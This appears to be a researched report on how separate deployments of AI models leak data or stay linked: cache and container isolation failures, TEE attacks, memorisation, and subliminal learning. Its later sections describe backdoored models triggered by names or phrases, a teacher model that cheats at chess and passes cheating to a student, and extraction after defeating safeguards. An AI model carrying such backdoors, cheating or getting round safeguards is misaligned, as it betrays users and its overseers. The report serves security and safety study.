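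In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat its memory encryption by placing a small device called an interposer between the processor and the memory chips. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an interposer built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. KU Leuven says the device for Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham, cost under 50 euros.

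Battering RAM extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme might have the necessary access. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator would have. It worked on newer machines with DDR5 memory and obtained signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

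TEE.fail obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. This may be even more damaging, because anyone with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running in a protected environment. The researchers ran AI software without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

An attacker can therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and set up a false service there, without breaking into the provider's building. If the hospital's computer accepts any genuine Intel processor, it could send its prompts to the attacker.

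AMD and Intel both replied that physical attacks are outside what their products promise to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged. For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends an integrity mode available on newer processors and advises customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. Companies market them as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its machines.

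The weakness is hard to repair because the encryption is deterministic. Under the same key, identical data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the result with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes, compared with about a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

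Some newer defences prove who holds the machine. AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud companies, and Intel lets owners sign certificates for their machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version that works across manufacturers. An organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer's computer checks that the attestation report comes from the same processor. This added about five milliseconds to the check. The check would expose a server in the attacker's home, but Sakurai assumes that nobody can tamper with the organisation's machines. If the hospital distrusts the cloud company, a certificate from that company doesn't help.

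Some attacks don't require physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a protected virtual machine by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says developers can prevent this by writing software whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. This would be difficult for a large AI service.

TEEs still stop a curious administrator who works only through ordinary software, and they force a determined operator to use much riskier methods. But the hospital has to trust the processor and GPU makers, the approved software, and whoever guards the building.

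### Air gaps

An air gap removes every live connection to the outside, but the hospital has to supply and trust the building, the machines and the staff. It also still has to bring in models, security patches and new medical guidelines.

Staff can carry files in on a drive. A one-way transfer device, or data diode, is faster. It is commonly an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever software runs on either side. A deployment with a permanent diode is not strictly air-gapped, because data can enter at any time.

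The receiver can't request missing pieces, so the sender repeats the data or adds error-correcting information. At one gigabit a second, sending Kimi K2.5's 560 gigabytes once would take about 75 minutes.

To import a file carefully, staff download it on a connected machine, check the supplier's digital signature and scan for known malicious code. They then transfer it, check the signature again inside the isolated network and try the new version on a test machine before the clerks use it. Mitchell reports that US agencies using Palantir's air-gapped system can keep refining their existing models with feedback from their own work, which reduces the need for new ones. The agencies still need patches for the software and drivers around the models.

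The deployment's remaining connection is the import route, and whatever enters through it runs with the access of the software it replaces. A signature proves who produced a file, but not that the file is harmless. If an intruder changes the supplier's software before the supplier signs it, the software still passes every check. Model weights are especially hard to inspect because they are billions of numbers, and no scanner can reliably predict how a model will behave in every situation. A harmful import could delete the hospital's records or make the model write weaker appeals against one insurer.

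An inward diode stops the imported software from sending the records out by itself. But the hospital still has to send its appeals to the insurer, and a tampered model, like Lampson's dishonest program, could hide information in the wording of letters that a clerk reads and approves. The hospital could limit this by using fixed forms for its appeals and having staff write the few free passages themselves. An air gap also prevents the provider from seeing how customers use its model, which can be a drawback as well as a benefit.

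### What each technique closes

In this table, "open" means that the technique alone does not close the channel.

| Technique | Another customer reads data directly | Another customer learns from timing or load | Provider's administrators read text in use | Live connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Closed unless the kernel or GPU toolkit has a flaw | Open | Open | Open |
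| Virtual machines | Closed unless the hypervisor has a flaw | Open | Open | Open |
| GPU partitions | Closed for GPU memory, barring memory faults | Partly closed | Open | Open |
| Network partitions | Closed for network traffic if the settings are right | Open | Open | Open |
| Dedicated machines | Closed on the machine itself | Closed on the machine, open on shared networks | Open | Open |
| Key for each customer | Closed for stored data | Open | Open | Open |
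| Trusted execution environment | Closed between separate protected machines | Open | Closed, except for physical attacks and some side channels | Open |
| Air gap on the customer's premises | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed, except for imports and exports |

### What dedicated capacity costs

An example shows how much idle time can add to the cost of dedicated machines. Suppose ten hospitals use the same large model, with these invented but plausible figures:

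- The model needs a server with eight GPUs. Each GPU costs $3 an hour, including power and maintenance, so a server costs $17,520 for a month of 730 hours.
- Each hospital uses 10% of one server's capacity on average.
- The hospitals aren't all busy at the same time, so their combined work never exceeds the capacity of two servers. The provider keeps a third as a spare.

| Arrangement | Servers | Average use of capacity | Monthly cost per hospital |
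|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool with one spare | 3 | 33% | $5,256 |
| One dedicated server each | 10 | 10% | $17,520 |
| One dedicated server and one spare each | 20 | 5% | $35,040 |

Dedicated servers cost 3.3 times as much here because each does 3.3 times less work. If each hospital could keep its own server 33% busy, each request would cost the same as in this pool. A large hospital group might manage that, especially if it ran less urgent jobs at night.

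Confidential GPUs would add little to the price of the pool if their software were configured well. If they reduced its capacity by 3%, each hospital would pay about $160 more a month. If badly configured software raised the loss to 35%, each would pay about $2,800 more a month.

For smaller models, a cheaper compromise is to give each customer a partition of a GPU instead of a whole one. NVIDIA lists seven partitions of 21 gigabytes each for one of its B200 GPUs. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 16 gigabytes and leaves about five for the KV cache and other working data. At $3 an hour, a whole GPU costs $2,190 a month, so each of seven customers would pay about $313 a month for a partition. The compromise works only if a seventh of the chip is fast enough for them.

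## How has separation failed in services already in use?

A leak in Cloudflare's Workers AI service put some customers' text into other customers' answers from 27 August to 9 September 2026. Nobody seems to have attacked the service.

### How Cloudflare's leak worked

The model was GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. When Cloudflare launched the previous version in June, it limited the context window, the most text the model can handle at once, to 262,144 tokens and planned to raise the limit later, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026). GLM-5.3's prefill machines had room for 681,280 tokens, which was enough for that window but not for the new one of 1,048,576 tokens.

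Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines because prefill mostly needs computing power and decode mostly needs memory. The prefill machines send the KV cache over the network to the decode machines, which store it in fixed blocks of memory called pages. When a request ends, the software leaves the old contents in its pages until another request overwrites them. KIberblick notes that this is common in serving software because it saves time.

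Suppose the hospital has just used the model to draft an appeal, and the insurer now sends 800,000 tokens of claims.

1. SGLang, the serving software, finds that the prompt doesn't fit, marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
2. A later step checks only whether the request has finished, not whether SGLang rejected it, so the request carries on.
3. The prefill machine fills a single page, for the placeholder.
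4. The decode machine reads every page reserved for the 800,000 tokens. All but one of them still hold whatever earlier requests left there, which may include the hospital's appeal.
5. The model writes a fluent answer based on those pages. The insurer receives it with status code 200, the standard web signal for success.

The insurer now has some of the hospital's text and an answer that isn't about its own claims, so the fault damaged integrity as well as confidentiality. Separate cache salts would probably not have helped, because a salt controls which stored entries a request may look up, and here the software read the wrong memory without looking anything up.

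Cloudflare's figure of 155 is the number of affected answers, not the number of customers whose text appeared in them. A prompt just over the limit cost about 95 cents at Cloudflare's price of $1.40 per million input tokens, so anyone who knew about the fault could have exploited it cheaply. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone did, and the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long documents.

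### Why the tests missed it

Cloudflare had relied on SGLang to reject any prompt that didn't fit. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) explains that Cloudflare's own tests checked status codes and whether answers streamed, but not whether the answers were correct. A leaking answer had the right code and streamed normally. If a tester had sent a 900,000-token prompt, the result would have looked like proof that the advertised context window worked.

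To find the fault, a test had to compare the answer with the prompt. For example, Cloudflare could have set up two test accounts, put a different unusual phrase in each account's prompts, and searched each account's answers for the other's phrase. This resembles the paired runs used to define noninterference. The tester doesn't need to guess which component will fail, but some prompts must be long enough to trigger the fault.

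On 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, another SGLang user had reported that the software produced garbage after an aborted request. This was a warning, although the report didn't describe a data leak. Fragments of several strangers' prompts can easily look like garbage to someone who wrote none of them, so such a report is a reason to check whose memory the model is reading.

In early August, Cloudflare published *Smaller, faster, safer*, which describes how it compressed the cache and the model's weights to fit more requests onto each machine. It also describes the integrity checks Cloudflare added because more requests now shared the same memory, but those checks didn't stop this leak.

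### The repair and the delay

Cloudflare fixed the fault within a day of hearing about it, but took much longer to explain it publicly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 |
| 8 September | Gadi Evron, of the security company Knostic, reports the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws |
| 9 September | Cloudflare reproduces the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident, withdraws the model at 14:00 UTC and restores it at 19:40 |
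| 19 October | The SGLang team releases version 0.5.22, which contains fixes |
| 26 October | Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts |

The prefill machines now have room for about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the window, and SGLang now rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. Either change alone would have stopped this leak. Cloudflare also compares the memory with the window before each deployment. KIberblick recommends that other operators repeat this check whenever they change the weights, the compression or how they split the model across chips, since each can change how much room is left. The fixes Digital Matters lists don't include clearing old pages, so customers still depend on the software never reading a page it hasn't filled.

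On the day of the repair, Cloudflare's public status notice reported "increased errors" with GLM-5.3. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the notice, lists a minor incident of about six hours. The notice was probably accurate about the interruption, since customers couldn't use the model while Cloudflare had withdrawn it. But it didn't mention exposed data, so a hospital that read it would have had no reason to ask whether its own text had leaked.

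The full account came almost seven weeks later. Some delay was reasonable, because other companies ran SGLang in the same arrangement, and attackers could have used a detailed description to exploit the bug before those companies could install a fix. That argument doesn't apply to a private message to the affected customers, which could have left out the technical details. Neither Digital Matters nor KIberblick found anything in Cloudflare's account about whether it had sent one.

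### Leftovers from the previous user

Reused resources had caused a similar leak at OpenAI three years earlier. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI explained four days later that its servers kept a pool of open connections to a cache and reused them for different users. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it.

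Usually the stray reply was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it matched what the next request expected and the software passed it on. OpenAI had just made a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. During one nine-hour period, the bug may have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active then. As at Cloudflare, the fault was in open-source software that mishandled abandoned requests, and the replies that leaked were the ones that looked valid.

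On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in a different product, Containers, that could expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on a disk. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found the flaw.

The SGLang team also found a wider group of related bugs, in which data arrives late instead of staying too long. Suppose the insurer cancels a request while a prefill machine is still sending its cache to a decode machine. The decode machine frees the memory and reuses it for the hospital. The rest of the insurer's data then arrives and overwrites part of the hospital's cache. According to KIberblick, this affected standard configurations from early 2025 onward. SGLang can now compare a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, before and after the transfer. The option is off by default because it takes extra time, and it doesn't yet work with every type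 of model.

Operators can also be wrong about what the next version of a component does. SGLang 1.0 came out on 4 December, and LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) promises clearer rules for compatibility and upgrades. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) reports that the new version rejects some settings that the old one ignored, adjusted or only warned about. This should make silent mismatches less common. But the release also replaces the program that directs requests to servers, and the replacement doesn't check customers' access keys. An operator that expected it to would have to put another program in front of it to check them.

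### Tests of 25 GPU clouds

Many AI companies rent hardware from neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 25 neoclouds on 32 clusters, or groups of connected servers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that the testers looked only for configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. These let them see information about other customers, escape from containers and virtual machines, and read other customers' data. The exposed information belonged to banks, telephone companies, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency.

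One provider's monitoring dashboard was supposed to display only the tenant's own machines, but it fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The testers noticed because their first dashboard also displayed another tenant's machine. With the key, they could see other tenants' project names, how busy their GPUs were, how many requests their models received and how long users waited for an answer. They could also see the customers of a tenant that was reselling its GPUs. If the hospital's model had run there, the insurer could have detected a surge in appeals without the timing experiments that researchers needed on shared AI services.

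Two other faults involved InfiniBand partition keys. One provider had created a new partition for its tenant but left the default one active, so the testers could list 532 machine names and endpoints, some of which revealed other customers. On another provider's cluster, the testers' four machines could see 80 machines on the network but couldn't reach each other in a basic connection test. This provider had also left out a key that protects the settings of network devices. It said it hadn't finished setting up the cluster and had rushed to hand it over.

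In the most serious case, a provider made several ordinary mistakes. It ran different tenants' programs on the same machines under a single copy of Kubernetes, software that decides which programs run where, even though the documentation for the product it used to separate tenants advised against this. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, its network rules let tenants reach each other, and its management interface was open to the public internet. These faults gave one tenant three possible ways to take over another's programs. The testers built an attack using one of these ways in an afternoon and tried it on a second account of their own.

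Another tenant on that cluster was a company that sells access to open models through OpenRouter. The hardware provider therefore exposed the prompts of that company's customers, who had probably never heard of the provider. An intruder might also have changed the answers, which is dangerous if a customer's software automatically runs commands from them. After several months of reminders, the provider fixed the problem, mainly by updating its software and following the documentation.

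Nanos and colleagues also found a mistaken assumption in the default settings of some network cards. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain a small computer that can enforce the separation between tenants. By default, the card trusts whoever administers the server it is plugged into. That makes sense in a company's own data centre, but a customer who rents a whole server is usually its administrator, and is also the person the card is meant to restrict. The team had checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one server that was open to it. A customer's changes to the card can also survive when the provider reinstalls the server for the next tenant.

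These findings show what can go wrong, but not how often. Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers behind the serious cases or state how many of the 25 had each fault, so no published count supports the "most" in their title. Outsiders can't repeat the tests or hear the providers' side. SemiAnalysis sells research and rates these companies, and it uses the article to promote its next ratings and its free checking tool. Still, the specific cases are credible, partly because the team verified many of the repairs or had written confirmation of them. In an earlier dispute, a provider's marketing team complained that a published sentence about visible endpoints damaged its brand, but said that its engineers had since fixed the keys, which more or less confirms the finding.

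### When there is only one barrier

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake exposes one tenant to another. By that standard, the monitoring dashboard was badly designed even before anyone misconfigured it.

NVIDIAScape, the container flaw that Wiz described in 2025, was still present at several providers a year later. The testers used it to escape from containers and gain full control of the surrounding system. That system was itself a virtual machine, so the escape didn't give them access to other customers' systems. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests don't show how strong that second barrier was.

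Wiz had found the same weakness at AI hosting companies in 2024. These companies let customers upload their own models, and a model file or its container can include program code. At Hugging Face, Wiz uploaded a model that ran its own code and found that weak separation behind the service could give it access to other customers' models. At Replicate, Wiz reached a shared queue of customers' requests, where it could have read or changed other people's prompts and results. Running customers' code was part of both services, and the mistake was relying on containers to isolate it. Both companies fixed the problems.

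A single credential can also be the only barrier protecting stored prompts. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent put one of the company's credentials in a public repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts, then tried the passwords and keys in them. The hospital could lose text this way even if the provider separated live requests perfectly, because the samples were stored copies.

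Trusted execution environments add a barrier against the machine's operator, but the serving software inside still has to read the prompts. On 8 November 2026, an intruder broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential AI processing, through another SGLang flaw, which let outsiders run their own code. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, states that the intruder could have watched requests on that server as the model processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users, as well as chat histories and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the protected environment.

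### What incident reports cannot show

None of these reports shows how often separation fails. Cloudflare's 155 answers can't be turned into a failure rate, because the accounts of the incident don't include the total number of prompts that customers sent over the limit. A list of known incidents also depends on which failures become public. SGLang appears in it twice, but other people can inspect its code and its public bug reports, while a company that writes its own serving software may fix the same kind of bug without telling anyone. A provider that publishes a detailed account can therefore look less safe than one that publishes nothing.

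Public complaints can't establish whether separation failed either. The security vendor cside reports that in June 2026 some users of Anthropic's Claude models said they had received answers to other people's tasks. It adds that Anthropic labelled the incident "elevated errors" and hadn't confirmed any exposure between customers. Users would see the same thing whether the cause was a leak like Cloudflare's, a model inventing a plausible task, or a mix-up in their own software. Only the provider's internal records could identify the cause, and only if they linked each answer to the memory the model had read.

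Providers often don't find the leaks themselves. Outside researchers discovered both of Cloudflare's leaks and reported one of them through a bug bounty programme. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together AI, that pays such bounties.

The best evidence about undetected leaks comes from an experiment reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*. Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. As bait, the prompts contained passwords, cloud access keys and web addresses that existed nowhere else, so if anyone used one, it would mean somebody had read the prompt.

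Intruders had been inside at least three companies that run AI models, one of them since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Resellers had also read prompts and passed them to other companies, even when the request was marked for zero data retention. In response, OpenRouter dropped three providers and stopped listing 125 model endpoints as suitable for zero retention. It said its own systems had not been compromised and that it had notified every customer who might be affected.

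Three is a minimum, because the bait reveals only readers who try to use it. These readers were mostly looking for credentials or data to pass on. An insurer that came across the hospital's appeals would want the arguments and would have no reason to try a password among them.

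## What still links two deployments that run the same model?

Suppose the hospital and the insurer run the same model in separate buildings, on separate machines and with separate staff, and no signal passes between them. Both copies still contain whatever was in the model's weights when the provider copied it.

The remaining links are of two kinds. Some let the hospital's actions affect the insurer's copy. These are forms of communication, however slow, and somebody can in principle cut them. The others are only correlations, meaning that the two copies behave alike because they have a common origin, and nothing the hospital does changes the insurer's copy. Isolation can't prevent correlation, because nothing has to cross the barrier.

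For example, the insurer can ask its own copy to write the strongest possible appeal against one of the insurer's refusals. The hospital's copy would probably write something similar, so the insurer learns roughly what to expect without observing the hospital. Noninterference still holds. The hospital can make this prediction less accurate by giving its copy instructions and documents that the insurer can't guess.

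### Training on customers' data

Training is the most direct way for the hospital's data to reach the insurer's copy. If the provider trains the next version of the model on the hospital's letters and then supplies that version to the insurer, its weights carry information from those letters.

Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it trains on, and it learns some passages so well that it can repeat them word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when someone recovers such a passage by prompting the model.

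Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested this in a setting close to the hospital's (*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of family doctors, then prompted it to write notes about the same patients. When the prompt contained only facts such as age, gender and occupation, about 5% of the generated text matched the patient's real notes. When it contained the patient's name, date of birth and latest visit date, along with the doctor's name and location, 95.9% of the generated notes included at least one passage copied from that patient's records. An insurer normally has all these details for the claims it handles.

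The model also revealed patients' diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. When prompted with the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. It scored much lower on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so it wasn't just inferring the diagnoses from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that every extraction study needs a comparison like this, because a capable model can reproduce text it never trained on, for instance by copying from the prompt.

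This experiment is closer to a worst case than to an average one. The notes still contained names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model was trained on the data three times. It was not later trained as a chat assistant, and such training might have made it less likely to recite notes. About 36% of the copied text was standard phrases that reveal little about anyone.

A model is much more likely to reveal a detail from its training data if the detail occurs there many times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to the training data of four small models, then tried to recover each one by prompting with the text that came before it. In one test, they used the same 50 details at different frequencies and recovered none when each occurred once, 36% at five times,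 90% at ten and 98% at 50. Some of the other models needed far more repetition. Medical records often repeat details because staff copy text from one note into the next.

Noor and colleagues' experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A company that sells claims software might fine-tune one model on letters from all its customers and then install a separate copy for each. Each copy could then contain other customers' letters, even if the installations were perfectly isolated. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes that deleting personal details before fine-tuning doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can often reconstruct them from the surrounding text.

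A stronger defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. The training software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. Formally, adding or removing one example may change the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. (This ε limits a ratio, unlike the one used earlier for total variation.)

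Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts with ε = 5. Capping without noise was unreliable, and for one model it increased extraction at 50 repetitions. But the noise lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47% for one model and from 87% to 74% for another.

The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the measured result of zero. At ε = 5, the permitted factor is e⁵, or about 148, and it covers one example. For a secret that occurs in 50 examples, the exponent grows to 250, so the guarantee provides no useful limit. The good result at 50 repetitions therefore applies only to the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, and a better attack might succeed.

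Commercial services add filters and train their models to refuse such requests, but these measures don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without defeating any safeguard. After defeating safeguards, the researchers recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments recovered at most a tenth of a book. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, so a letter that the hospital sent once should be much harder to recover.

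### What the providers' terms allow

Whether this link exists depends mainly on the provider's terms, which differ between consumer and business products. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as services that collect users' conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company train on conversations unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, it may train on conversations that the user has rated and on material flagged for safety review. If users allow training, Anthropic can keep their new conversations for five years instead of 30 days, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training, but deleting a conversation does not change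 a model that has already trained on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's promise is in its commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow two exceptions, when a customer turns on a setting that permits training and when it has a model fine-tuned for its own use. OpenAI (2026) also promises not to share one customer's custom model with anyone else. Customers largely have to trust that the companies keep these promises.

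The hospital could still end up under weaker terms without noticing. A clerk who drafts an appeal in a personal account is working under the consumer product's terms. The hospital may also send the same letters through other software, and PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software contracts often give vendors broad rights to train on customers' data.

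### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every patient detail from a deployment's output may not make the rest safe for training another model. Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can pass on its traits through text unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, in a study that *Nature* published the following year as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

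*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design, which works as follows:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. The researchers remove any output that mentions the trait.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

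The student often names the cat, especially if it and the teacher share a base, meaning they began as copies of one model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

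Cloud and colleagues explain this by the common starting point, and a simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. On any input, this alters the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student then takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

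Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways. A student that started from different weights has a different J, and the argument no longer works.

Later experiments found that a common base makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than did every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

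| How teacher and student differ | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of the data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a base gave no advantage in another set-up, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only from its finished text. According to Tang and colleagues, other researchers have also passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose.

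*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it stronger for some traits than for others and nearly absent in one model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when training all the weights.

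Traits less harmless than a preference for cats can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists, which contained neither names nor French, did the same for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at computer chess raised its student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%. In both cases, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than ordinary text.

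Subliminal learning requires training, so two isolated copies can't influence each other this way just by running. The risk arises if someone trains the hospital's copy on material that the insurer's copy wrote. For instance, a clearinghouse might sell AI-written claims letters with the names removed. If the insurer had tuned its copy to favour refusals, some of that tendency might pass to the hospital's copy, and the shared base model makes this more likely. These studies concern habits and skills, so they don't show that a particular patient's diagnosis could pass between models this way.

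### Flaws that every copy inherits

If a model has a backdoor, bias or other weakness before the provider copies it, every deployment starts with that flaw. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because staff carry the flaw in with the model.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model concede a dispute whenever it reads a certain phrase. The attacker can trigger it without any connection between the two deployments, by getting the phrase into one of the letters that the hospital and the insurer are supposed to exchange. Ordinary weaknesses can be exploited in the same way. If the insurer experiments on its own copy and finds wording that confuses it, that wording will probably confuse the hospital's copy too.

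The effect of common flaws is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose each copy misreads a treatment guideline in 1% of cases. If the errors are independent, both copies misread it in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01%. If the errors always coincide, both misread it in 1% of cases, which is a hundred times as often. In between, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the error rate of each copy and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

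*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. If each copy fails in 1% of cases, that correlation means both would fail in about 6,800 of a million cases, instead of the 100 expected if their failures were independent. This figure is only illustrative, because forecasting is a different task with a much higher error rate. The hospital and the insurer also give their copies different instructions and documents, which should make their errors coincide less often.

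Correlated errors matter when people rely on one copy to catch the other's mistakes, though the correlation doesn't make either copy less accurate. If both copies overlook an exception that entitles a patient to treatment, the insurer wrongly refuses the claim and the hospital doesn't appeal. If their errors were independent, the hospital's copy would miss the exception in only 1% of the cases where the insurer's copy had missed it, compared with about 68% if the correlation were 0.68.

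Adding more copies helps little because their errors are correlated. A group of n forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies with ρ = 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the same study, a simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy alone.

### Do different models fail differently?

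The hospital could instead choose a model from another company, which would probably help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

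A different name doesn't guarantee a different model either. In the same data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These are higher than the 0.68 for copies of one model, but the two studies used different questions and measured errors differently, so the figures don't show that rival models are more alike than copies. Some correlation is expected between any sensible forecasters, because they will all have been wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

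*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that we can't call agreement between models excessive without first deciding how much to expect from independent models, and that the expected level depends partly on which questions and models we include. For instance, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% under purely random rankings. Some of the difference is to be expected, because good independent judges would also agree about badly qualified applicants.

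The hospital would learn more by giving both candidate models a few hundred of its own past cases with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. It can then compare that rate with the rate expected if the models' errors were independent, which it can calculate from each model's own error rate.

### Shared updates and suppliers

Two copies that start out identical usually keep receiving the same updates, so a faulty update can stop both, though a single update can also repair them.

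Updates can carry information too. Suppose the hospital complains that the model gives up too easily in disputes about a certain drug, and the provider corrects this in the next version. The insurer can compare the two versions and infer that somebody complained. It couldn't tell who, and with thousands of customers the evidence would be weak. This still counts as communication, because the insurer's copy would have been different if the hospital hadn't complained. The provider can prevent it by keeping corrections for one customer out of the model that others receive.

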